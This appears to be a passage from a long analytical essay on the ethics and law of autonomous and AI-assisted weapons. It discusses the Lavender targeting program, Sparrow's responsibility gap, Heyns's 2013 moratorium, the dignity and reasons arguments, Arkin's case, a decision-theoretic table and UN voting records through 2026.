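Checking that the target was a man could catch some errors, such as when the program had marked a phone that now belonged to a woman. If half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women and the officers caught every one, the check would still miss 1,850 men. According to B., most mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

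For these men, the approval did not change who would be attacked. According to the officers, the program had in effect chosen the individual, and the person approving the strike did not know why. If so, these deaths came very close to being decided by a machine, although no machine launched a weapon. The officers were following a policy of not checking further, so automation bias alone doesn't explain this.

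People nevertheless made most of the decisions that determined how many would die. They set the threshold, permitted attacks on family homes and decided how many civilians they were willing to kill. If a commander had lowered that number to zero, far fewer people would have died, even if Lavender had produced the same list. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have affected any of these choices.

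The approval also gave an officer the chance to refuse a strike, for example after recognising a name or hearing a child on the phone. A fully autonomous weapon would have removed even that small chance. But another program could do the job of a reviewer who checks only whether the target is a woman.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, there may be no person who can fairly be held responsible. This problem is called the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because we owe that even to our enemies.

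His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has decided to do this itself, without malfunctioning, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden.

The aircraft's programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they had warned the military that it could attack the wrong people, the military accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its programmers could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

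Armies would probably hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell goes astray. Sparrow objects that this becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous, because the officer ordered it into battle but could not control whom it attacked.

Sparrow argues that the machine itself can't be held responsible either, because we can only hold someone responsible if we can punish them, and punishment has to be something they can suffer. No one would accept switching off or smashing a computer as punishment for a massacre. He concludes that armies should not use weapons of this kind. He finds a similar problem with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

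Lavender leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility. One person who worked with its developers said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, whoever made that choice can be blamed for predictably making the program more likely to mark civilians. The commanders who approved the list reportedly knew the error rate, so they could not claim that its mistakes were unexpected.

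The greater danger is that everyone blames someone else. The developers can say the list was only advice, the officer can say the army told him to trust it, and the commander can say an officer had approved the name. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports that human rights organisations have warned about both gaps in responsibility and approval becoming routine. But several people can share responsibility for one death, and an inquiry with access to Lavender's records could examine each person's conduct separately, as the American military did after Kunduz.

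### Command responsibility and recklessness

Many lawyers would reply to Sparrow that the law can already hold commanders responsible for killings they did not carry out themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing war crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine was written for human subordinates. A machine can't commit a crime, so a commander can't be guilty under this doctrine for what a machine does.

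With Lavender, however, there were human subordinates. It is hard to show that they committed a crime, because an officer who honestly but wrongly believes that a man is a fighter may not be guilty of one.

Recklessness is a more direct basis for holding someone responsible. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so prosecutors there would have a harder case, though the moral blame would be the same.

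If the officers' account is right, there is a strong argument that commanders were reckless, because they knew that about one name in ten was wrong and their only routine check could not detect most of those errors. A defender could answer that the country had just suffered a massacre and that slower checks would have let fighters escape. That defense is serious when the target is about to launch a rocket, but much weaker when he is a junior member asleep at home. One officer said the army did not consider such men worth an expensive bomb.

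People cannot always be held responsible on the grounds of recklessness. If an approved drone attacks a school bus because of a flaw that no test revealed, nobody has ignored a known risk, so Sparrow's problem of having no one to hold responsible remains.

A military could try to solve this by having a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The victims' families would then know whom to hold to account, and an officer who expected to answer for mistakes would have a reason to demand better tests. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If a general volunteered to go to prison whenever lightning killed a civilian, we would not think he had killed anyone.

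### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard say in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) that responsibility is meaningful only if it is fair to attribute it to the person and she accepts it as a judgment of her own moral character. An officer who signs a form because the job requires it has not accepted responsibility in this sense.

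Nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do, so someone who accepts responsibility for one takes what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. She uses the weapon hoping that it never does anything terrible, and agrees to bear the blame if it does. They think this is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

If an autonomous jammer cuts off a hospital's radio by mistake, the officer can often switch it off and repair some of the damage. If a drone kills a nurse, the officer may accept blame and risk her own reputation, but that does nothing for the nurse, who never agreed to risk her life.

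One objection is that commanders have always taken this kind of risk. A general can't fully predict what his soldiers will do, but we don't say he must never send them into battle. A defender of Taddeo and Blanchard can reply that a soldier who murders a prisoner is himself responsible, so the general doesn't bear all the blame. That reply works only for deliberate crimes. A frightened soldier who reasonably mistakes a farmer for a fighter may not be to blame either, and most people accept that risk in a just war.

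Lavender fits the idea of a gambit badly, because there was so little uncertainty about the overall result. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance of attacking 100 marked people without a single mistake is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000. An officer approving one name could hope that this one was right. A commander approving thousands could not reasonably hope that they all were. He was accepting a cost that he knew other people would pay, which is worse than a gamble and makes him easier to hold responsible.

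Lowering the threshold was closer to a real gambit if nobody had measured the error rate among the new names. But checking another sample of a few hundred names would have reduced that uncertainty. Taddeo and Blanchard's argument has more force against a weapon that stays unpredictable after its users have done everything they reasonably can to understand it.

Their requirement that someone accept responsibility also looks unmet. The military denies the practice existed, so it has not named anyone who accepts blame for its errors. B. approved dozens of names a day but did not think his judgment had contributed anything.

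### What real approval would need

The procedure the IDF describe, with an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander, could provide real approval, but rules cannot guarantee the conditions needed for that.

The reviewer needs enough time to check each name. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If a proper check took half an hour, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. An army that could not spare those analysts would have to attack fewer people or delay some attacks. The officers said that saving this time was one of the main reasons for relying on Lavender.

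The reviewer also needs information that could reveal a mistake. A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 87 why a man is on the list. The reviewer would have to see the evidence behind the score, find out who is using the phone now, and look for signs that the man is a civilian. Some of this information should come from a source that the program did not use, or the reviewer may repeat the program's error. Before the strike, someone has to confirm that the man is in the house and find out who is with him.

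Giving reviewers more time and information achieves little if they can't refuse a target. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. An officer who expects to be shouted at will approve doubtful names, even if the rules let him reject them. A safer rule would treat a name as rejected until a reviewer found enough evidence to approve it, so that the person would be spared if the reviewer ran out of time. Commanders would also have to stop rewarding officers for the number of targets they produced.

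Finally, the military needs a record of refusals and the reasons for them. If independent checks show that 10 per cent of the names are wrong but reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors. A low refusal rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a very accurate list would give reviewers little to refuse. Supervisors could test whether reviewers are checking carefully by secretly adding names they know to be wrong and removing them before any strike, much as airports test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans.

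The IDF could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent investigator compare the number of names that Lavender proposed with the number that analysts rejected. The investigator would also need records of the people killed. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a report by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, relays a claim by +972 Magazine that the military logged as a terrorist everyone who was killed after being flagged. If that is true, the military's files would show almost no mistakes, however many there were.

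## The 2013 UN report and the case against letting machines decide to kill

Careful reviewers would catch many of a targeting program's mistakes, but Christof Heyns thought a person might need to make the decision to kill even if the program made none. Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings and reported to its Human Rights Council. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". He urged governments to stop work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

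Philosophers have offered two main arguments that it is wrong to let machines decide to kill. One is that it violates the victim's dignity, and the other is that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. Their opponents answer that if machines killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do, refusing to use them would mean more innocent deaths.

### The pause that Heyns proposed

When Heyns wrote, no army had deployed what he called robots with full lethal autonomy, and the governments able to build them said they had no plans to use them. He did not find this reassuring, because armies had first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacking with them. He also thought that a technology gets harder to control with time, because its risks are hard to see before anyone has built it, and by the time they are clear, powerful interests depend on it.

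Heyns therefore asked every state to adopt a moratorium, or temporary ban, on testing, producing, buying, selling and using these weapons. It would last until states had agreed on an international framework. A panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy would report within a year. He praised the first version of the Pentagon's directive as "a form of moratorium", but the directive let officials approve a weapon at any time.

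The report also includes arguments in favor of autonomous weapons. Heyns accepted that machines would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that they do not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns thought some autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war, such as one that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield.

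But Heyns called the question of whether a machine should decide to kill "an overriding consideration". If it should not, he argued, no level of technical skill could justify using the weapon, even if it saved lives on average, because he believed that a person must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". When he presented the report, he told the council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

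Heyns also argued from history. After the world wars, leaders who had personally made the central military decisions founded the United Nations, and nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. He attributed this to insisting that people take responsibility for killing. That is weak evidence, because fear of nuclear weapons could also explain why no world war followed, and personal responsibility had not stopped those leaders from bombing cities.

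Heyns asked only for a pause because he left open whether letting machines decide to kill is always wrong, writing about what would follow "if the answer is negative". If it is always wrong, a permanent ban would seem to follow, while a pause makes sense for someone who thinks the objection may be right but is not certain. The issue is still unsettled, and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, opens with the question of whether it is ever desirable for a machine to decide if a person lives or dies.

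### The dignity argument

The dignity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intentionally killing someone wrongs him unless whoever chooses him as a target can understand what it means to end a human life.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the machine makes that choice, and it understands nothing about human life.
3. Therefore, people who use such a weapon wrong everyone it kills, even if it works perfectly.

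The conclusion applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Even if the law allows a soldier's enemies to kill him, he would still have a complaint about how they did it.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds. Heyns reports that Asaro believes the laws of war implicitly require a human to make the decision to use lethal force. If so, every death that a machine decides on is an arbitrary killing, which human rights law forbids. Heyns notes that elsewhere we let a machine judge whether a ball has crossed a line but not decide a court case, and that legal systems are reluctant even to try someone who is absent.

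Robert Sparrow, who wrote about the responsibility gap in 2007, developed the most careful version of this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. What we do to him has to be a response to him, for example to the fact that he is fighting us. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant is acknowledging that the man might have had a right not to be attacked. If a weapon selects the man by itself, nobody seems to have acknowledged this.

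The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that people can show mercy by deciding not to kill even when killing is permissible. A soldier might let an enemy go because he looked young and terrified. The American airman over Serbia who steered his missile away from a church was avoiding a wrong target, which is different from mercy. A programmer could program a weapon to spare anyone who looks under 20, but the weapon would be following a rule, and the decision to be merciful would be the programmer's.

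### A shell does not understand life either

The obvious objection is that artillery shells and landmines don't understand the value of life either. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner who chose the shell's target does understand it. But so does an officer who chooses to attack with an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow concedes much of this. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there. When a soldier lays a mine, there may be no fact yet about who it will kill. If these soldiers can still respect the people they kill, it is hard to see why the officer with the autonomous weapon cannot. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves go further and call the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

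One reply, which Heyns gives, is to accept that landmines are wrong for the same reason. He says this was among the reasons for banning them. The reply is consistent, but it rules out a lot. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow's answer to Jenkins and Purves, mentions mines that defend a fixed installation, in marked places fenced off from civilians. Someone who ignores the signs and climbs the fence dies without anyone having chosen him. Most people would probably find that less troubling than a drone searching a town for targets, but both are wrong under the first premise.

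A better reply is that autonomous weapons leave more of the decision to the machine. A gunner judges that it is right to shell a certain trench now, but an officer who sends a drone to search a district for two days has made a judgment only about the district as a whole. Sparrow observes that the more supporters praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out its commander's intention.

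If this reply is right, the objection is a matter of degree. A Harpy that searches a small area for twenty minutes is close to a shell, and a drone that hunts for people for days is not. Horowitz, who worries more about drones that patrol and search than about simple munitions, takes the same view of dignity. He is also less troubled by weapons that defend a fixed position, such as a South Korean gun aimed at the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, where almost anyone in its sights would be a lawful target. (He compares such weapons to a clearly labelled electric fence.)

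But if the objection is a matter of degree, the dignity argument implies that making a weapon safer can also make it worse in one respect, as Horowitz illustrates with the Harpy. A version that recognised hospitals and spared the radars on their roofs would protect more people, but it would also leave more of the deciding to the machine. The argument's supporters can reasonably accept this and say that saving the patients matters more, but they then have to give up the idea that the objection overrides everything else.

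### Respect as a shared convention

Sparrow has another answer to the comparison with mines and missiles. He grants that an officer can have a relationship with the people her weapon kills, but thinks it is one of disrespect. Whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on what people in a society understand it to mean. Soldiers may burn an enemy to death with a lawful weapon, but they may not mutilate his corpse, even though it feels nothing, because mutilation expresses contempt. Sparrow cites public hostility to killer robots as evidence that people see sending a machine to kill someone as treating him like vermin.

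This explains how an autonomous weapon could be worse than a helicopter that fires the same missile and causes the same injuries. It also applies even if the machine is only a tool, because killing someone with a tool can be contemptuous.

The weakness of this argument is that conventions change. If armies used these weapons for thirty years and people grew used to them, the disrespect might disappear, along with the reason for the ban. Public hostility is also ambiguous evidence of concern for dignity, since people may dislike the idea because they expect the weapons to malfunction. Nor does public opposition show that the objection is correct.

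Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but thinks it is strong enough to justify working for a treaty. That seems too confident if the weapons would save many lives, because we normally expect a better reason than shared distaste before we let people die. If the weapons would save few lives or none, a widely shared sense that they are degrading would be a good reason to ban them, just as it is a good reason to ban mutilating corpses.

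### What people mean by dignity

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey have both objected that people use the word "dignity" too loosely in this debate. It can mean the worth that every person has and that a torturer ignores, a death without pain or humiliation, or a standard that decent societies keep to. An autonomous weapon that killed a soldier instantly would humiliate him less than a bayonet would. If "undignified" only means "a horrible way to die", it applies to most deaths in war.

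Horowitz asks why being shot through the head by a machine is worse than being clubbed by a person or set on fire. He suspects that the dignity argument "may romanticize warfare". The British army had nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, and the men who fired the shells and machine guns did not reflect on each casualty.

Opponents of autonomous weapons may be claiming that everyone is entitled to have a person first consider whether to kill them. If the person must consider each individual, this rule also forbids artillery barrages and most of modern war. If considering the group is enough, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a particular column of tanks has met the requirement.

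The claim is most convincing between these extremes, where nobody has considered a situation much like the one in which the person dies. The Russian V2U drones that appear to have had no radio link would be an example, if they really search for signs of human activity and attack what they find. Some attacks that a human approves also fail this standard. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds listening for a man's voice before he approved a strike would not have seriously considered whether to kill that man.

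### The reasons argument

Purves, Jenkins and a third philosopher, Bradley Strawser, have a different argument, which does not depend on dignity. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that disputes the argument, explains that they are willing to suppose that machines could one day make moral decisions as well as people do. They think using the machines would be wrong even then:

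1. A killing in war is fully right only if whoever decides on it acts for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill but cannot act for moral reasons at all.
3. Therefore, its killings are never fully right, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would have picked.

They support the first premise with a hypothetical racist soldier, who hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. When a state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he joins the army and happily kills enemy soldiers. He follows every rule and never harms a civilian. Most people still feel that something is wrong with what he does, and that an army should not deliberately recruit men like him, so his reasons must matter.

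A machine does not hate anyone, so their closer comparison is with a sociopath who kills the right people but is not moved by any moral reason. They argue that if it would be wrong to staff an army with such sociopaths, it is also wrong to staff one with machines that have the same defect.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is always a strong reason against using the weapons, but that saving enough lives could outweigh it. Their conclusion is therefore more modest than Heyns's "overriding" objection, and easier to defend.

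### Soldiers who kill from hatred

Real soldiers often kill for bad reasons, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that this makes machines morally preferable to them. Ordinary troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee that they will, whereas a machine cannot act for right or wrong reasons. According to the paper, only ideal soldiers would be better than machines.

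Whether this follows depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason compared with killing from hatred. Suppose soldiers kill 100 enemies, 80 for the right reasons and 20 from hatred. Machines would have killed the same 100 for no reason at all. If n is how bad it is to kill one person for no reason, and h is how bad it is to kill one from hatred, the machines are better when

100 × n < 20 × h

which means that killing from hatred has to be more than five times as bad as killing for no reason. Someone who thinks a machine's lack of reasons is no moral defect (n = 0) will always prefer the machines. Someone who finds a sociopath nearly as disturbing as a racist will prefer the soldiers. The argument that soldiers also kill from hatred is therefore not enough by itself, unless hatred is very common in the army or the machine's defect is slight.

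Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also point out that armies do not choose to have sociopaths. It is regrettable that some get in because they are hard to screen out, but a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would be morally different. An army can train and punish its soldiers to reduce the number of killings from hatred, but no training would make a drone kill for the right reasons. Still, a commander who knows that a fifth of her soldiers' killings come from hatred, and sends them anyway, has accepted those killings to some extent. The difference between foreseeing a defect and choosing it matters less as her predictions become more accurate.

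### Whose reasons count?

Michael Robillard has raised a more damaging objection, that the machine doesn't need reasons because the people who use it have them. This fits how we think about other weapons. Nobody objects that a bullet has no reasons, because the person who fired it does. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly observes that robots "inherit their goals from us". If an officer sends a drone to stop an invasion, stopping the invasion is the reason for every death the drone causes.

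Defenders of the reasons argument can reply that the officer has a reason to launch the drone but no reason to kill this man instead of the man next to him, because she doesn't know that either of them exists. But the same is true of a gunner who shells a trench, so the argument would also be an objection to artillery, which it was not meant to be.

The argument seems to face a dilemma. If the weapon is a tool, the officer's reasons are the ones that matter, and the second premise is wrong because the weapon doesn't decide anything. If the weapon is enough of an agent to make real decisions, it is less obvious that it cannot have reasons. The argument works only if the weapon can decide but cannot have reasons. Nobody thinks a landmine's pressure plate decides anything, so a drone that attacks whatever scores above 0.6 would have to differ from the plate in some way that makes it able to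 decide.

One possible difference is how much judgement the software replaces. Matching a radar signal to a list involves little judgement. But suppose a program estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, estimated the military value of the target, and then chose whether to attack. A human commander making that choice would weigh reasons, which we could ask her to explain. The program would only produce a number from calculations that nobody can fully interpret, so neither the officer who launched the drone nor the programmer could tell us why the program classed those particular deaths as acceptable.

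So the reasons argument is weak against simple munitions and stronger against weapons that make judgements of this kind. The dignity argument led to much the same conclusion from different premises.

MacIntosh (2017) would not accept even this. He compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we hand a task to an agent we don't directly control, and people have long dealt with this in morality and law. The comparison works well for control, since a general cannot fully predict his soldiers either. But a soldier who makes a choice the general did not foresee can still make it for good reasons and explain it afterwards, so the comparison works less well for reasons for acting.

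### Ronald Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that, in his view, a robot would only have to do better than the average human soldier, not be perfect, and he thinks the average is low. His main evidence is a 2006 survey from the Iraq War by the US Army's Surgeon General. The paper describes the number of war crimes that American soldiers admitted to, or saw and did not report, as "staggering". Many also said they did not know what counts as a war crime.

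Arkin proposes building an "ethical governor" into the weapon. This software would check planned attacks against the laws of war and block any that would break them.

Sparrow doubts that the governor could work in a city. Whether an attack is acceptable depends on things like the importance of the target, other ways of reaching it and what the enemy will do next, and the software would need something like human intelligence to assess them. Arkin also suggests that a person could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning, and others have suggested that a weapon could ask for instructions in difficult cases. Sparrow replies that recognising a difficult case takes the same judgement as resolving one, so we can't rely on a machine whose judgement we don't trust to know when to ask.

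Sparrow thinks Arkin could be right in simpler settings. There are few civilians under the sea or in an air battle, and tanks look different from cars, so machines might identify these targets more reliably than people do, though recognising surrender would still be hard. This limits what Arkin's case can justify, because the soldiers in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents among civilians, where human conduct was worst but machines would also have the most trouble.

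The survey also shows nothing about how a robot would have behaved on the same streets, so Arkin's claim remains a prediction.

### Is doing better than soldiers enough?

If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, Arkin's supporters would say that refusing to use them means more civilians die. Heyns mentions the view that armies might even have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups have argued that an army with precise bombs should use those instead of less discriminating ones.

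Sparrow objects that the right standard is perfection. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemies, he can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. That is true, but a commander choosing between two forces is in a different position. She has not killed anyone yet, and whichever force she sends will probably kill some civilians by mistake. If perfection were the standard for sending a force, she could not send soldiers either. Sparrow would reply that we can at least reasonably demand perfect conduct from soldiers, even though they rarely achieve it, but we know in advance that we can't reasonably demand it from machines.

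Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. If civilians near a battle would choose autonomous weapons over soldiers, it seems strange to overrule them for the sake of human dignity. Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced, because the attacker is in effect offering people a choice between two risks to their lives. He is right that their preference does not justify the attack, but if the attack will happen anyway, it still seems a good reason to use the safer weapon. In their response to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves likewise suggest that choosing the weapon that kills fewer civilians is consistent with respecting people.

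Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders in a just war should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk. Blog of the APA notes that this argument justifies spears, guns, tanks and remotely piloted drones. One could easily extend it to autonomous weapons, but Strawser's principle applies only if the safer method is not itself unjust, so it cannot answer someone who thinks that letting a machine decide to kill is unjust.

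Fewer deaths per war might not mean fewer deaths overall. Heyns worries that governments will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. For example, if soldiers would fight ten wars with 1,000 civilian deaths each, 10,000 civilians would die. If machines cut the deaths to 800 per war but governments fought 14 wars, 11,200 would die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. Arkin's case is therefore strongest when a war is already under way and an army would otherwise send soldiers on the same mission.

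### A decision table for an uncertain minister

A defence minister may find all these arguments partly convincing. Suppose she has to decide whether to permit autonomous weapons in a war that has already begun. Trials and simulations suggest that in the coming campaign the weapons would kill 500 people, 80 of them civilians. Soldiers would kill the same 420 enemy fighters but 100 civilians. Permitting the weapons would therefore save 20 civilians. (All these figures are invented.)

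She is unsure whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill. If it is wrong, each of the 500 deaths involves an extra wrong that would not have occurred if a soldier had made the decision.

| Policy | If the objection is sound | If the objection is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the weapons | 80 civilian deaths and 500 wrongful machine-decided kills | 80 civilian deaths |
| Refuse the weapons | 100 civilian deaths | 100 civilian deaths |

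She should permit the weapons if she is sure that the objection is unsound. Even if she is sure that it is sound, she still has to decide whether avoiding 500 such wrongs justifies losing 20 lives.

To compare the policies when she is unsure, she needs two more numbers. Let p be the chance that the objection is sound. Let w be how bad the extra wrong in one machine-decided kill would be, as a fraction of how bad it is for a civilian to die. The expected cost of permitting the weapons, measured in civilian deaths, is then

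80 + p × 500 × w

and the cost of refusing them is 100. She should refuse if

p × 500 × w > 20, or p × w > 0.04

If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the objection is sound, p is 0.2, and she should refuse if w is more than 0.2, meaning that the wrong would be more than a fifth as bad as a civilian's death. She should do so even though she thinks the objection is probably false. At w = 0.5, permitting the weapons has an expected harm of 130, so refusing is clearly better. At w = 0.05, the expected harm is only 85, and she should permit them unless she is more than 80 per cent sure of the objection.

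The number of lives at stake matters just as much. If the weapons killed as many civilians as soldiers would, any serious doubt would be a reason to refuse, because she would risk a moral wrong and save no civilians. If soldiers would kill 300 civilians instead of 100, using the weapons would save 220. With p still at 0.2, she should then refuse only if each killing decided by a machine involved a wrong more than twice as bad as a civilian's death. Few people would believe that, especially since most of the 500 are enemy soldiers whom her army may lawfully kill anyway.

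Other facts can change the answer. If the weapons also saved 40 of her own soldiers, and she counted their lives equally, w would have to exceed 0.6. But her estimate of 80 civilian deaths may leave out rare disasters. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw shared by all the weapons kills 3,000 more civilians, the expected toll rises by 30, to 110. Refusing would then be better even if she saw nothing wrong with a machine deciding to kill.

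### What the calculation assumes

The table treats a moral wrong and a death as things she can measure on one scale. No experiment would show her whether w is 0.05 or 0.5. She could ask herself how many civilian deaths she would accept to have people make all 500 decisions. If she would accept at most 25, w is about 0.05. But her answer might change from day to day, and the right policy could change with it.

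Many people who object to machines deciding to kill would reject the question. Heyns holds that if the objection is sound, no number of lives can justify using the weapons, so w is in effect infinite. Infinity multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so even a one-in-a-million chance that the objection is sound would require the minister to let any number of civilians die rather than use the weapons. Someone else could claim that failing to protect civilians is also infinitely wrong. Both policies would then be infinitely bad in expectation, and the calculation could not choose between them.

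She could avoid the problem by acting on whichever view she thinks more likely, but this rule ignores how much is at stake. At p = 0.2 she would treat the objection as unsound and permit the weapons even to save a single civilian. If p rose to 0.51, she would refuse them even if they would save 1,000 lives. Giving w a large but finite value is less neat than either alternative, but only that option lets both her doubt and the number of deaths affect her decision.

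The table also counts the wrong once for each death. But if the government commits the wrong by adopting the policy, the wrong might be the same for 500 deaths as for 5,000. Suppose adopting the policy would be as bad as 50 civilian deaths. At p = 0.2, the wrong counts as 10 expected deaths, which is fewer than the 20 lives saved, so she should permit the weapons. The case for permitting them would get stronger as the war went on, because the number of lives saved would keep growing while the wrong stayed the same.

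It also assumes that soldiers' killings involve no comparable wrong, which is false if the reasons argument is the sound one. Suppose soldiers would kill a fifth of their 520 victims out of hatred, which is 104 killings for the wrong reasons. If each is as bad as a killing for no reason, permitting the weapons adds 396 wrongs instead of 500, and the value of w at which she should refuse rises from 0.2 to about 0.25. If a killing out of hatred is five times as bad, the soldiers' killings are worse overall, and the reasons argument supports permitting the machines.

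Refusing to add up lives does not by itself justify a ban. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, note that most defenders of these weapons have argued from consequences, as Arkin does. Simpson and Müller defend the weapons without weighing total deaths. Like Sparrow's argument about responsibility, their defence assumes that what is right in war does not depend on summing harms across people. A minister who disregards the table will still need to decide whether the weapons treat each person fairly.

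Heyns's pause is a third policy she could choose. It would give people time to improve the arguments and would avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. In 2013 it would probably have led to few deaths, because armies had no weapons of this kind that could have replaced soldiers. If Arkin's prediction came true for some kind of mission, 20 more people in the example would die in each campaign fought during a pause, and those deaths are irreversible too. She would then have a good reason to exempt that kind of mission and keep the pause for the others.

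## What states and the public object to

States never agreed to the pause that Heyns proposed in 2013, but most of them now say they want international rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiating such rules. A few of these governments have said plainly that a machine should never decide to kill, but many others have talked about the laws of war, the risk of accidents or their own security. Some countries that oppose a treaty also say that people must stay in control.

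### The votes in New York

Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. At the review conference in December 2021, most members wanted to start negotiating new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks in 2022. By then 40 countries had called for new law, including Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan and Sierra Leone. China was one of them, but wanted the law to cover only the use of these weapons.

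Nobody has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and supporters of new rules have won every vote there by a wide margin.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

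The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the 2024 figures from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Stop Killer Robots reported the 2025 committee vote. The source for October 2026 is The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

Every UN member sits on the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on a resolution before the full assembly does, but turnout differs between the two votes. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour in committee and 164 in the assembly less than four weeks later. The 163 votes in favour in October 2026 were cast in committee, so they should be compared with the 156.

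Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions has hardly changed since 2023, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The assembly first asked the Secretary-General to collect views. In 2025, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". In 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves. About 160 states were still in favour, which suggests that their support was more than politeness.

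The opponents have changed more. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six votes against in December 2025, from Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution. India voted against in 2023 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. In October 2026 the same countries voted against as in December 2025, except Burundi. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

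### Five days in Geneva

The assembly can only recommend negotiations, so the decision was up to the CCW's 128 members, whose next review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September, their group of government experts had agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from that text, including 66 CCW members, just over half the membership.

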